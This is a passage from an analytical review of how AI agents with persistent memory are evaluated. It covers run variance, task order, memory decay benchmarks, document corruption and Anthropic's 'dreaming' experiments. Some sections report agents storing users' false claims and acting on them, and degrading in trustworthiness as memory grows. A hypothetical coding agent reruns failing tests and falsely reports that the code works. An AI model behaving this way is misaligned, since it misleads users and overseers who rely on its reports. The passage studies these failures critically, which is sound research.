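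The same dependence makes a run hard to repair. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, point out that if a browser crashes during a task, an evaluator can't just repeat that task at the end. The agent will already have done the later tasks without whatever it would have learned from the interrupted one.

### Whether memory adds variance

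Ye and colleagues ran each setup three times and measured variance by the standard deviation of the scores. They compared each method with the memory-off copy in 12 groups of tasks, for 24 comparisons. The standard deviation was higher with memory in 17 comparisons, and more than 50% higher in 11 of those. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, for example, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank.

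These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If memory had no effect on variance and scores were normally distributed, about 31% of such comparisons, or 7 of the 24, would still show an increase of more than 50%. Both methods are also compared with the same memory-off runs, so a baseline that is unusually steady by chance inflates the increase for both. The two largest increases, 600% and 429%, come from a group in which the baseline's standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

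Further tests gave mixed results. With six runs, ReasoningBank had the higher standard deviation in five of WebArena's six groups. Its standard deviation was higher in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memory may well add variance, but there is stronger evidence that runs can differ by several points with or without it.

### The effect of task order

WebArena's default order starts with easier tasks. With memory off, the agent passed about 75% of the first tasks but under 40% at some later points. An agent that learns in this order draws its early lessons mostly from successes. Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks in two ways and ran each method three times in each order.

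| Benchmark and method | Memory off | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, AWM | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, AWM | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

Shuffling the tasks turned ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain on WebArena into an average loss of 4.5 points. On VisualWebArena, it did slightly better in the shuffled orders, so shuffling does not always lower performance.

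Ye and colleagues report only one set of scores for the memory-off copy. The copy carries no memory between tasks, but some WebArena tasks change the sites, for instance by posting to the forum. Running the copy in the shuffled orders too would test whether these changes caused part of the loss.

Order affects other methods too. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that a memory system using GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1 when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.6 when tasks came in random order. Adding new experiences to memory in batches of five, grouped by task type, recovered 45% of the loss. In *The Past Is Prologue* (2026), two methods built memories from programming tasks in several orders, and the finished memories scored differently on the same test. A controller that rejected some proposed updates raised the scores and reduced the differences. No single order is best for every method, since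 Evo-Memory's agents did better with hard tasks first.

### Lessons written without enough information

Ye and colleagues read a sample of ReasoningBank's lessons to find out why memory did harm, and found that many were plausible but did not apply. The researchers attribute this to underspecification, meaning that the model writing the lessons lacks information about the environment or the task.

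Nobody had told the model that the agent could only use a browser, so it repeatedly recommended programming interfaces that the agent could not reach. It also advised asking the user for confirmation, although there was no user to reply. An agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

An ambiguous request can also lead to a useless lesson. One task reads, "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." To pass, the agent had to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but it gave medical advice instead. It then saved a lesson to ask about a patient's symptoms before giving medical guidance. Faulty grading had a similar effect. In another task, the agent correctly reported spending of "$0.00", but the grader accepted only "0". The agent concluded that it should have checked for purchases under other accounts.

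Ye and colleagues then gave the lesson-writing model the grading criteria, error messages from the browser, and instructions to avoid the unsupported actions. This recovered 2.9 of the 5 points lost in the first shuffled order and 1.1 of the 4.1 lost in the second. Underspecification therefore seems to be part of the cause, but the agent still did better with no memory. A deployed agent would also rarely have the grading criteria.

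### Other tests of the same methods

Hajimiri and colleagues tested whether an agent would do better without memory if it could use the tokens saved to work on the task. They compared three memory methods (AWM, ReasoningBank and one that writes skills as code) with an agent that had no memory but could take 15 steps per task instead of 10. They also removed duplicated text from the web pages the agent without memory read. Over 655 WebArena tasks and three runs, that agent had the highest average score with each of three models. With Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 44.8%, compared with 39.3% to 41.0% for the agents with memory, and it used fewer tokens.

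The extra steps do not explain the whole difference. Hajimiri and colleagues also ran Gemini without memory on unaltered pages with the usual 10 steps. Its average, weighted by the number of tasks, works out to 41.4%, still at least as high as the scores with memory.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest re-test of ReasoningBank in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They built at least eight separate memories for each combination of model and benchmark and tested them on held-out tasks. The effect ranged from −0.8 to +1.5 points on spreadsheet tasks, from −1.0 to +2.3 on command-line tasks, and from −5.4 to +4.2 on simulated household tasks. *Memory Tax* reports larger effects in both directions. ReasoningBank raised success on household tasks from 52.2% to 62.7%, while using more than three times as many tokens, and lowered the score on a shopping benchmark from 45.9 to 34.3.

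A defender of these methods could argue that memory is of little use in the tasks tested. Hajimiri and colleagues concede that their tasks are largely self-contained, and that memory might be worthwhile where later tasks depend on earlier ones. How the agent retrieves its lessons also matters. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports gains across 27 task streams when the agent retrieved each skill only for the kind of task that had produced it. A rule that helped with one kind of task could lower performance when the agent applied it to every kind.

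### How many runs a small gain requires

An evaluator can estimate in advance how many runs a comparison needs. For two equal groups of runs, one with memory and one without, the number in each group is

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² σ² / Δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation of whole-run scores and Δ is the true gain. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists. If σ is 4 points and Δ is 3 points, then

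*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 3² ≈ 28.

The study needs 28 runs with memory and 28 without. Detecting a gain half as large would take 112 runs in each group, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain.

A standard deviation of 4 points is realistic for small test sets. Zeng and colleagues found a typical value of about 4.1 on their 53 command-line test tasks. Scores over all 812 WebArena tasks vary less. The *p*-values that Ye and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 or 1.3 points, so detecting a gain of 1.5 points would take about 11 runs per group. They made three, and later six, so their results don't rule out a small benefit from ReasoningBank in the default order.

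Studies that introduce new methods have usually made few runs. Zeng and colleagues examined 178 results in nine papers. Six results were averages of three runs, 20 came from a single run, and for the other 152 the papers did not state the number. None included an estimate of variance. The new method typically beat its strongest competitor by 3.4 points, and detecting a margin of that size would take 5 to 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark.

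Repeated runs are sometimes affordable. Ye and colleagues put the cost of one pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini at about $25, so 56 runs would cost around $1,400, plus the cost of memory. A frontier model would cost much more. Freezing each finished memory and testing it many times on held-out tasks can reduce the number of runs needed, because it averages out the noise in testing, though not the differences between memories. Zeng and colleagues estimate that this would cut the runs needed on the command-line tasks from 23 to about 3.

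### Large gains that repeated runs cannot explain

A gain of 30 points is easy to detect, but repeating the experiment will not reveal a fault in the grader. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains from methods that improve an agent's prompts, skills or memories. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, an improved prompt raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 11.5% to 51.0%. Most of this gain came from answer formatting rather than better mathematical reasoning. The grader accepted only a bare integer, and adding one sentence about the answer format to the original prompt raised the score to 69.3%. Under a corrected grader, the model scored 80.3% with the original prompt and 82.8% with the improved one.

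On the benchmarks where Zeng and colleagues found and repaired such faults, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Gains of 5 to 8 points remained on questions that require finding several documents, because the agents had become better at searching. On the household tasks, where Zeng and colleagues found no fault in the grading, the best methods still gained about 11 points.

Noise can also mislead an agent while it is improving itself. SkillOpt-Lite, which revises a skill document, keeps a change if it raises the score on a small validation set. GEPA, which rewrites prompts, keeps a change that does better on three training tasks and uses validation scores to choose which version to revise next. Zeng and colleagues followed eight runs of each on command-line tasks. The methods recorded validation gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers tested the saved versions eight times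 on the same validation tasks, the results ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2, because the methods had repeatedly kept changes that scored well by chance in a single test.

### What a report should contain

A claim that stored experience improves an agent should come with at least four things:

- Several complete runs, each starting from an empty memory, with the score of every run. *RRSI* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own harnesses, also separates two kinds of uncertainty. It resamples the tasks to estimate how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, and repeats the whole process to see whether the improvement recurs. On one benchmark, the score rose from 34.2 to 37.9 the first time and 38.2 the second.
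- Several shuffled task orders as well as the default. If every run uses a different random order, the same runs measure both sources of variation. The memory-off copy should receive the tasks in the same orders.
- A strong memory-off copy, with a current model, a harness that works well without memory, and a grader that someone has checked for correct answers marked wrong.
- Matched computation. *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (2026) provides this by giving the agent without memory a second attempt that uses a similar amount of computation.

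## Studies of decline over many sessions

Several studies looked for harm from repeated sessions. An agent that learns something useful in every session may still get worse overall if its notes lose details, mix up similar facts or preserve mistakes. In AgentStream, stored experience lowered some agents' scores. But a test designed to find harm may be unable to detect improvement. If an agent starts with a perfect score for remembering what its user said, that score can only stay level or fall, even if the agent gets better at solving problems.

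### Four ways for memory to fail

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, introduced AgingBench to measure how an agent's reliability changes after deployment. They distinguish four ways in which its memory can fail:

- Compression: the harness summarises a session before anyone knows which details will matter. A user states the dose of a medicine, and the notes keep only "a daily medication".
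- Interference: similar entries pile up and the agent retrieves the wrong one, confusing John Smith with John Smyth. This can happen even if the notes have lost nothing and no fact has changed.
- Revision: a fact changes and the agent goes on using the old version, for instance by treating a cancelled premium plan as active. Running totals are especially fragile, because one missed expense makes every later balance wrong.
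- Maintenance: someone compacts, cleans or moves the memory store, and a recurring Tuesday appointment disappears.

The first version of the benchmark, from May, covers seven scenarios and 14 models. The agents keep facts from research papers, track a user's constraints and budget, record project decisions, plan software or handle a mixture of subjects. In two scenarios they manage their own files. A program generates the facts, so the researchers can control how often facts change and how many names are easy to confuse. The roughly 400 runs last from 8 to 200 sessions, but the main results come only from runs of 8 to 12 sessions.

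Zhu and colleagues test agents that, in each session, read their notes, do a task and answer questions about earlier sessions. The harness then condenses the session into the notes for the next one. They plot accuracy against the session number and calculate a half-life, the number of sessions until the agent has lost half its ability. On facts from research papers, eight models had half-lives of 4.9 to 7.9 sessions with the default summaries, which are deliberately lossy. With a more careful summarising prompt, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120B never lost half their ability during the test, but Qwen3-8B did no better. The rapid decline therefore reflects poor note-taking as much as the limits of the models.

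### Finding the faulty part

When an agent gives a wrong answer, the fact may be missing from its notes, or the agent may have failed to find it or to use it. Zhu and colleagues separate these causes by asking the same questions under three conditions. Let *A*₁ be the agent's accuracy with its own memory. Let *A*₂ be its accuracy when a program finds the relevant facts in the agent's notes and puts them in the prompt, and *A*₃ its accuracy when the prompt contains the correct facts from the original record. Then

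- retrieval error = *A*₂ − *A*₁,
- writing error = *A*₃ − *A*₂,
- utilisation error = 1 − *A*₃.

Suppose the agent answers 35% of questions correctly with its own memory, 50% when the program searches its notes, and 90% when given the correct facts. Of the 65 percentage points of error, 15 come from retrieval, 40 from writing and 10 from utilisation. A better search tool would recover at most 15 points, so the designer should first change how the agent takes notes.

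Across three models, total error stayed between about 60% and 82%, but the causes differed. With research papers, the agents mostly failed to use facts they could read. With constraints and budgets, the facts were usually lost from the notes. In one of the scenarios with self-managed files, nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors came from writing to the files, while a large share of a Llama model's errors also came from retrieval. Zhu and colleagues treat these figures as a guide to repairs and do not claim that every failure has a single cause.

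By contrast, agents that kept their own files usually wrote down what they needed but then answered too soon. In the scenario that Zhu and colleagues used for two agent harnesses, Claude Code and OpenHands, the files scored 0.77 to 0.85 for fidelity, but the agents' recall scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.74. The agents reopened their files, and they looked things up more often before correct answers than before wrong ones.

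Utilisation error is the part of this analysis closest to reasoning, because the agent has the facts and still gets the answer wrong. If this error shrank over sessions on equally difficult questions, the agent would be getting better at drawing conclusions from what it knows. An evaluator could use AgingBench's three conditions to measure this change, although Zhu and colleagues use them to find out what to repair.

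### Good behaviour with the wrong facts

AgingBench's lifestyle assistant provides the most direct evidence that steady behaviour can hide a change in quality. Zhu and colleagues tracked how often the assistant explicitly violated the user's constraints and, separately, how precisely it remembered them. Violations stayed near zero while precision fell. The eight models with default summaries had precision scores between 0.37 and 0.67. The assistants still discussed budgets and preferences in the expected way after losing the underlying figures, and their wrong answers sounded confident.

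For example, suppose a user has a dining budget of $309 and a travel budget of $450. After several rounds of summarising, the notes record only that the user "sticks to a dining budget". If the user asks for a restaurant, the assistant recommends a modest one and mentions the budget. But if the user asks how much is left for dining, it confidently calculates from $450, the travel budget. A monitor that counted violations would record none in either case.

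The two scores can diverge because an agent has to do something definite to break a rule, so a vague answer nearly always complies. Tone, self-description and the order of tool calls can also stay the same when an agent forgets a number. The Agent Stability Index mostly compares an agent's present behaviour with its past behaviour, so it would probably change little for such an assistant. A company would notice the loss only by asking the assistant for facts that the company already knew.

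The same gap could hide improvement. An assistant that breaks no rules in session 1 can't do better on that measure in session 20, even if it has become much better at planning within the user's limits. In this experiment, however, the accuracy of stored facts fell, and the assistants may have reasoned just as well as before from the wrong numbers.

Keeping a running total requires memory as well as some inference, so a model that adds correctly will still get the wrong balance if its notes omit an expense. Larger models were not reliably better at this. The average error in the user's budget was 157 with Llama-3.1-8B, 64 with Qwen3-14B and 227 with GPT-4o. More careful summaries reduced Gemma 4's error from 132 to 51 but raised gpt-oss-120B's from 124 to 180. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the problem is how the notes represent a changing total, and suggest storing the total explicitly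 or recalculating it at intervals.

Most of AgingBench's scores could not have shown improvement, because they measure recall, and an agent can do no better on a recall question than forget nothing. The agents that manage their own files also write code, which the benchmark runs against tests, and their test scores could rise as they gain experience with a project.

### A user's opinion becomes a standing rule

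Notes can also do harm by preserving a claim that the agent should not have accepted. Language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. This is called sycophancy, and it usually affects only one conversation. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the agent also saves the user's claim in its notes, in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*.

In one task, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and describes a method of keeping everything, called Sentimental Archiving. The agent records in its user profile that the user prefers this method. In a new session, the user requests a decluttering guide for clients and doesn't mention the method. The agent tells the clients to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

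The benchmark has 1,600 such tasks, which the researchers gave to 16 models in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Each task starts with a five-turn conversation. The agent can save a claim in a user profile, a memory file or a reusable skill. The researchers then delete everything except what the agent saved and ask three neutral questions in a new session.

Agents saved the claim in 10.1% to 72.8% of runs, depending on the model and harness. How the user worded the claim also made a large difference. In Hermes-Agent, they saved 74% of claims presented as a signed note, 57% of those presented as a procedure and 23% of those presented as an opinion. In OpenClaw, they saved 77% of procedures and 7% of opinions.

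A separate model, Kimi-K2.6, graded whether the agent's later answers sided with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or applied it beyond its original scope. Mao and colleagues found an average failure rate across these four measures of 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. On 50 tasks that a human also graded, Kimi's grade was within one point of the human's on a five-point scale for 88% of answers. A one-point error can turn a pass into a failure, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But in all 32 combinations of model and harness, agents sided with the claim more often after saving it.

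The note may not have caused the whole 32.5-point difference, because agents could be more likely to save claims they find convincing. The difference was 28.4 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, and 25.3 points when they compared runs with the same model and harness. Newer models failed less often. In Hermes-Agent, the average failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models in four families, the failure rate was still higher when the agent had saved the claim (40.8%) than when it had not (16.8%).

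Part of the harm seems to come from how the agent words the note. In 38.8% of runs, the saved version gave the claim more authority than the user had, such as by turning a passing opinion into a settled preference. In 25.0%, it left out that the claim came from the user. Experiments with the model MiniMax-M3 also suggest that wording matters. After the user spent two turns asking the agent to correct or delete its notes, Hermes-Agent's failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.9%, about the same as in runs that had saved nothing. Three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes, so the corrections had probably changed how the agent worded or treated them. The failure rate fell less when the user took the claim back in conversation without mentioning the notes.

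### Consistent answers from a bad premise

An agent that has saved a false note can look consistent while its reasoning gets worse. Suppose a hurried programmer tells a coding agent that the billing tests fail at random and to rerun them until they pass. The agent saves the note "Billing tests are unreliable; rerun on failure." From then on, it treats every failure in those tests as chance. When a real fault makes a test fail one time in three, the agent reruns the test, sees it pass and reports that the code works.

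The agent uses the same method in every session, so it would score high on similarity of tool use. It would also describe itself in the same words as in earlier sessions, and it would get full marks on a test of whether it recalls what the programmer said about the tests. But it no longer considers whether a failed test might be evidence of a fault, although it would have done so in its first session. A copy with memory turned off would investigate the failure and might find the cause.

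The underlying model can still reason as well as it did, and deleting the note would restore the old behaviour. But if a stored method of diagnosis counts as better reasoning in practice, a stored assumption that stops the agent from diagnosing has to count as worse. Mao and colleagues measured something close to this by grading whether a claim had entered the agent's reasoning. Saving the claim raised the rate at which this happened by 21.3 points on follow-up questions in a different field from the original conversation.

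Mao and colleagues' tasks include no cases where the agent should rely on what the user claims, so an agent could score well by saving nothing that users tell it. PAST-Bench rewards an assistant for saving the user's corrections, and agents gained a great deal there by doing so, but the same habit leads to failure in Mao and colleagues' tasks. A test of improvement would have to mix sound and unsound claims and follow the agent for more than two sessions to find out whether it gets better at telling them apart.

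### Damage to the work itself

An agent's mistakes can also persist from one session to the next in the documents it edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

The researchers avoid needing an answer key by using edits that can be undone. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, is told to merge them back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. The researchers chain ten such round trips, for 20 edits in all. The model receives the documents as the previous edit left them but keeps no notes between edits.

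A program written for each type of document compares the result with the original. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, which on average lost half of the documents' content by the end. The table shows the percentage of content that five of the models preserved.

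| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

The damage accumulates because each edit starts from a document that earlier edits have already corrupted, and the lost content is not restored. However, the rate of loss does not increase. Gemini lost 13.4 percentage points in the first ten edits and 5.7 in the next ten. It preserved 80.9% of the document after ten round trips, whereas keeping 96.8% on each trip would have left about 72% (0.968¹⁰). Most sets of documents had fewer than ten possible edits, so the later rounds repeated earlier ones, and the details those edits tended to break may already have been broken.

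Small early differences did not reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal after two edits and nearly 16 points apart after 20. Results also depended on the type of document. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python files without loss, but even Gemini kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. The four models that Laban and colleagues tested with basic tools for reading and writing files and running code lost another 6 points on average, though a better harness might help.

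The models stored nothing, so they did not change between the first edit and the twentieth, and only the material they were editing did. Errors in a company's reports could likewise increase over a year because of small corruptions in its files rather than anything in the agent's notes.

DELEGATE-52 cannot currently measure learning because the models keep no notes. To measure it, an evaluator could let the agent keep notes, such as a reminder to compare the ledger's totals before and after every merge, and give it a fresh document for each round trip. If the notes helped, the agent's loss per round trip would fall from session to session compared with that of the memory-off copy.

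### Safe behaviour as memory grows

A memory that selects for task success may also preserve methods that succeed in undesirable ways. In *TAME*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) call the result "misevolution", in which task scores hold steady or rise while trustworthiness falls. The usual update rule keeps any strategy whose task score passes a threshold, regardless of its safety or honesty, so an unsafe shortcut that works is as likely to stay as a sound method.

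To look for decline, Cheng and colleagues gave agents streams of ordinary tasks in science, mathematics, tool use and code. After each task, the agent learned only whether its answer was correct. At the end of each stage, they froze the agent's memory and gave it a separate set of 298 to 946 questions about safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness, omitting any that did not apply. The trustworthiness score is the percentage of acceptable responses.

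The table gives GPT-5.2's scores with an empty memory and after the last stage. DC keeps a running cheat sheet, ReasoningBank stores general lessons, and TAME is the researchers' own method.

| Field | DC | ReasoningBank | TAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 71.4 → 78.2 | 81.3 → 79.8 | 81.7 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics | 68.3 → 66.7 | 69.0 → 67.3 | 70.4 → 71.1 |
| Tool use | 66.4 → 60.4 | 75.8 → 58.1 | 76.2 → 72.8 |
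| Code | 78.7 → 80.0 | 84.6 → 84.4 | 85.7 → 84.7 |

With ReasoningBank, trustworthiness scores fell in all four fields, both for this model and for the study's other model, Qwen3-32B. Most of the drops were small, but the one in tool use was 17.7 points. With DC, the scores in science rose by nearly 7 points. Experience from harmless tasks can therefore make an agent's behaviour less safe, but it does not always do so.

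There is less evidence that agents trade safety for success. Qwen with ReasoningBank did so in mathematics, where it solved 78.0% of a set of competition problems, compared with 35.3% for the plain model, while its trustworthiness fell from 55.0% to 50.7%. In tool use, though, GPT-5.2 with ReasoningBank did worse than the plain model on both measures. It completed 44.8% of tasks, compared with 48.6%, and was much less trustworthy.

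The measured effect of experience depends on the baseline. On the science questions, plain GPT-5.2 scored 60.7% for trustworthiness, and the same model in ReasoningBank's harness scored 81.3% before it had stored anything. An evaluator who compared the final score of 79.8% with the plain model's score would attribute a 19-point gain to experience, but the final score was 1.5 points lower than with the same harness and an empty memory. The task scores have only the plain model as a baseline, so part of Qwen's large gain in mathematics may also come from ReasoningBank's instructions.

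TAME tries to prevent the drift by attaching a warning about possible risks to each stored lesson and by keeping an estimate *Q* of how useful the lesson has been. After a task, a model assigns each lesson the agent used a score *c* from 0 to 1 for its contribution to the result. The estimate then changes to

*Q* + α*c*(*r* − *Q*),

where *r* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and α is 0.2. A lesson with an estimate of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.8 moves to 0.58 after a success and to 0.42 after a failure. Over both models and all four fields, TAME's trustworthiness ended lower than it began in six of eight cases, by at most 3.4 points. It slowed the decline but did not stop it.

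Unlike most of AgingBench, this design can show improvement as well as harm, because it uses the same fixed questions to test saved memories and an empty memory. Some of the trustworthiness scores did rise, but the questions do not test problem-solving.

### Sessions without a reset

*No Reset*, a late-2026 paper by Romain Froger and co-authors, examines agents whose environment is never reset between tasks. According to a news report, *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026), they built continuous versions of two established benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, in which conversation history, memory, files and the effects of earlier actions carry over between tasks. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as this material accumulated.

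Froger and co-authors also tried to remedy the decline with sequential reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make actions that led to good results more likely. Developers commonly apply it to one isolated task at a time, so the model never has to deal with the consequences of its work on the previous task. Sequential reinforcement learning trains the model on series of tasks, in which an early action can make a later task easier or harder. Voss reports that this training made agents more reliable in continuous sessions and that the benefit extended to kinds of tasks they had not trained on. The news report does not give the size of the decline or the benefit, and the paper was still under review, so both findings are provisional.

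Even if these results hold up, they would not show that an agent improves through its own work, because the training happens before deployment. Such training might still make that improvement more likely, since a model that has practised on long sequences could learn to keep its files in order and leave itself useful notes.

Running the same tasks with and without a reset can reveal improvement as well as harm. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* uses this comparison for machine-learning research. It subtracts the result with a reset from the result without one on 32 tasks per agent, leaving out the first task of every stream because there is nothing yet to carry over. The effect varied widely between agents and kinds of task. Agents with a history generally found useful solutions earlier, but for some the advantage was small or soon disappeared.

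As with the long runs in *EdgeBench*, neither comparison separates what an agent has learned from the state of its workspace. Here the workspace can also hurt performance, as an agent may fail a late task because of a broken file it left behind earlier. An evaluator could test for this by adding a run in which the agent keeps its notes but gets a clean copy of the files.

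## Reports from deployed agents

Companies that deploy agents can report individual cases, such as a mistake an agent stopped repeating, or figures, such as the completion rate before and after memory was turned on. The most detailed cases are in Anthropic's research article on agent memory, published on 6 November 2026. They come from Anthropic's own experiments rather than customers' work, and Anthropic sells the agents it tested.

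### Two games of Pokémon

Anthropic had two of its models play *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which the player explores a map and wins badges by defeating gym leaders. Each model had a folder where it could write notes and reread them later. The table shows each game after about 10,000 steps, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) and РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина*.

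| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Folders | 225 | 3 |
| Characters of notes | about 978,000 | about 43,400 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Anthropic attributes the difference to what the models wrote down. Sonnet 3.7 often created a new file for a battle, an item or a character, and these notes went out of date as the game moved on. At one point it spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files. Fable 5 recorded strategies and rules it had worked out, which it could not have read off the screen later.

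The explanation is plausible, but Fable 5 is also a much newer model and might have won four badges with Sonnet's notes, or with none. Giving each model the other's folder would help separate the effect of the notes from that of the model. The comparison also doesn't show whether either model played better at step 10,000 than at step 1,000. Players keep their badges, so a player whose skill never changes will still collect more over time.

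With one run per model, luck also affects the results. During an Anthropic employee's public livestream, Sonnet 3.7 won two badges on its second attempt, according to the blog post *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* That attempt may have lasted longer than 10,000 steps. An earlier Anthropic comparison of two other models, recounted by the blogger qingze, had a similar result. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was stuck in the second town, while the newer Opus 4.6 had tidier notes, with 10 files, and had won three badges.

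### A building on the wrong side of the mountain

Another of Anthropic's experiments involved Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A player who steps off a one-way ledge near the entrance lands back on the road to the cave. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, a building where the player's creatures recover, as a landmark. The building is by the western entrance, but Claude had noted that it was on the eastern side, so when Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain.

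Qubit reports that, with the wrong note, Claude fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous city and never reached Cerulean City, on the far side of the cave. Anthropic then ran dreaming, its review of stored notes between sessions, on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the session's word-for-word log, then found and corrected the mistake. Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

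This is a better design than comparing Sonnet 3.7 with Fable 5, because both continuations used the same notes, except that a review had corrected one copy. It is a small version of the saved-copy design. If both runs also started from the same point in the game with the same number of steps left, a stronger model or a better start can't explain the result.

A single pair is still weak evidence. If dreaming has no effect and Claude reaches the city in half of all continuations, then in a quarter of pairs the corrected run will succeed and the uncorrected one will fail. Only pairs with different outcomes would help show whether dreaming has an effect if Anthropic repeated the experiment. With no real effect, six such pairs would all favour the same condition only about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶).

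The pairs would also need to start from different folders. This folder contained a serious mistake, so a review could improve it a lot. Estimating the average effect of dreaming would require folders picked at random, including sound ones that a review might make worse.

Both runs measured progress through the game. Noticing that a note contradicts the log takes some inference, but the corrected agent was probably no better at exploring caves than before it made the mistake. A third run with the false note deleted would show how much of the benefit came from no longer believing the note.

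### Databases and company documents

Anthropic also used the database questions from Continual Learning Bench. Each question began a new session, and after answering, the agent received the correct solution and could write notes. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, lists the average scores:

| Model | Memory off | Memory on | Gain |
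|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

These gains in task success are large, but as in the original benchmark, they can come from knowledge of one database. The agents' notes are more informative about how they worked. According to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), the older Sonnet 4.6 saved only untested guesses, whereas Opus 5 saved rules it had checked, along with past answers and warnings about traps. Checking a guess before relying on it is part of good reasoning, but this is a difference between models, and Opus 5 may have checked its guesses from the first question. Instructions to record only failures reduced the gain, so the wording of a harness's prompt can change how much an agent appears to learn.

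A third experiment did follow stored material over many sessions. Anthropic gave agents running on Opus 5 about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May, and the agents built a wiki from them over 128 successive sessions. Anthropic tested the wiki at different sizes by asking the model 25 questions, which it had to answer using only the wiki. The answers met 13% of the grading criteria after 2 sessions and 48% after 128, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*.

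The rise shows that the wiki became more useful, but covering more documents would make it more useful even if the agents wrote the last page no more intelligently than the first. An ordinary search tool without the wiki met 53% of the criteria, more than the finished wiki did alone. The two together met 61% and saved about 20,000 tokens per question. However, an 8-point advantage on 25 questions is only about two questions, and the tokens saved have to offset those used in 128 sessions of writing. РБК-Україна reports that in a separate test on documents about company mergers, accuracy was 87% with a knowledge base built by dreaming and 73% with ordinary search. PyTorchKR reports no clear benefit from a wiki on another task, where finding a single document was usually enough.

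### Sixfold completion and 90% fewer mistakes

When Anthropic launched dreaming in May 2026, it reported that completion rates at Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, "went up ~6x in their tests". Harvey ran these tests itself, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the baseline, number of tasks or model version. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so a sixfold rise means Harvey's agents previously completed at most about 17% of the test tasks. The claim could describe a rise from 2% to 12% or from 16% to 96%.

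Anthropic's description also suggests that Harvey's agents remembered tool-specific patterns and workarounds for file-type problems. An agent may need this knowledge to finish a task, because it can't revise a contract in a file it can't open, but the knowledge doesn't make it better at legal argument.

Another figure from the launch is a 90% drop in first-pass mistakes with memory at the Japanese online retailer Rakuten, recorded in the third-party site jc-aiwiki's notes on an Anthropic talk of 7 May. The percentage alone doesn't show how many mistakes there were. A fall from 200 to 20 would be hard to attribute to chance, while a fall from 10 to 1 might be due in large part to an easier month. The strength of the claim also depends on who counted the mistakes, and on whether Rakuten ran agents with and without memory over the same period or compared one month with an earlier one.

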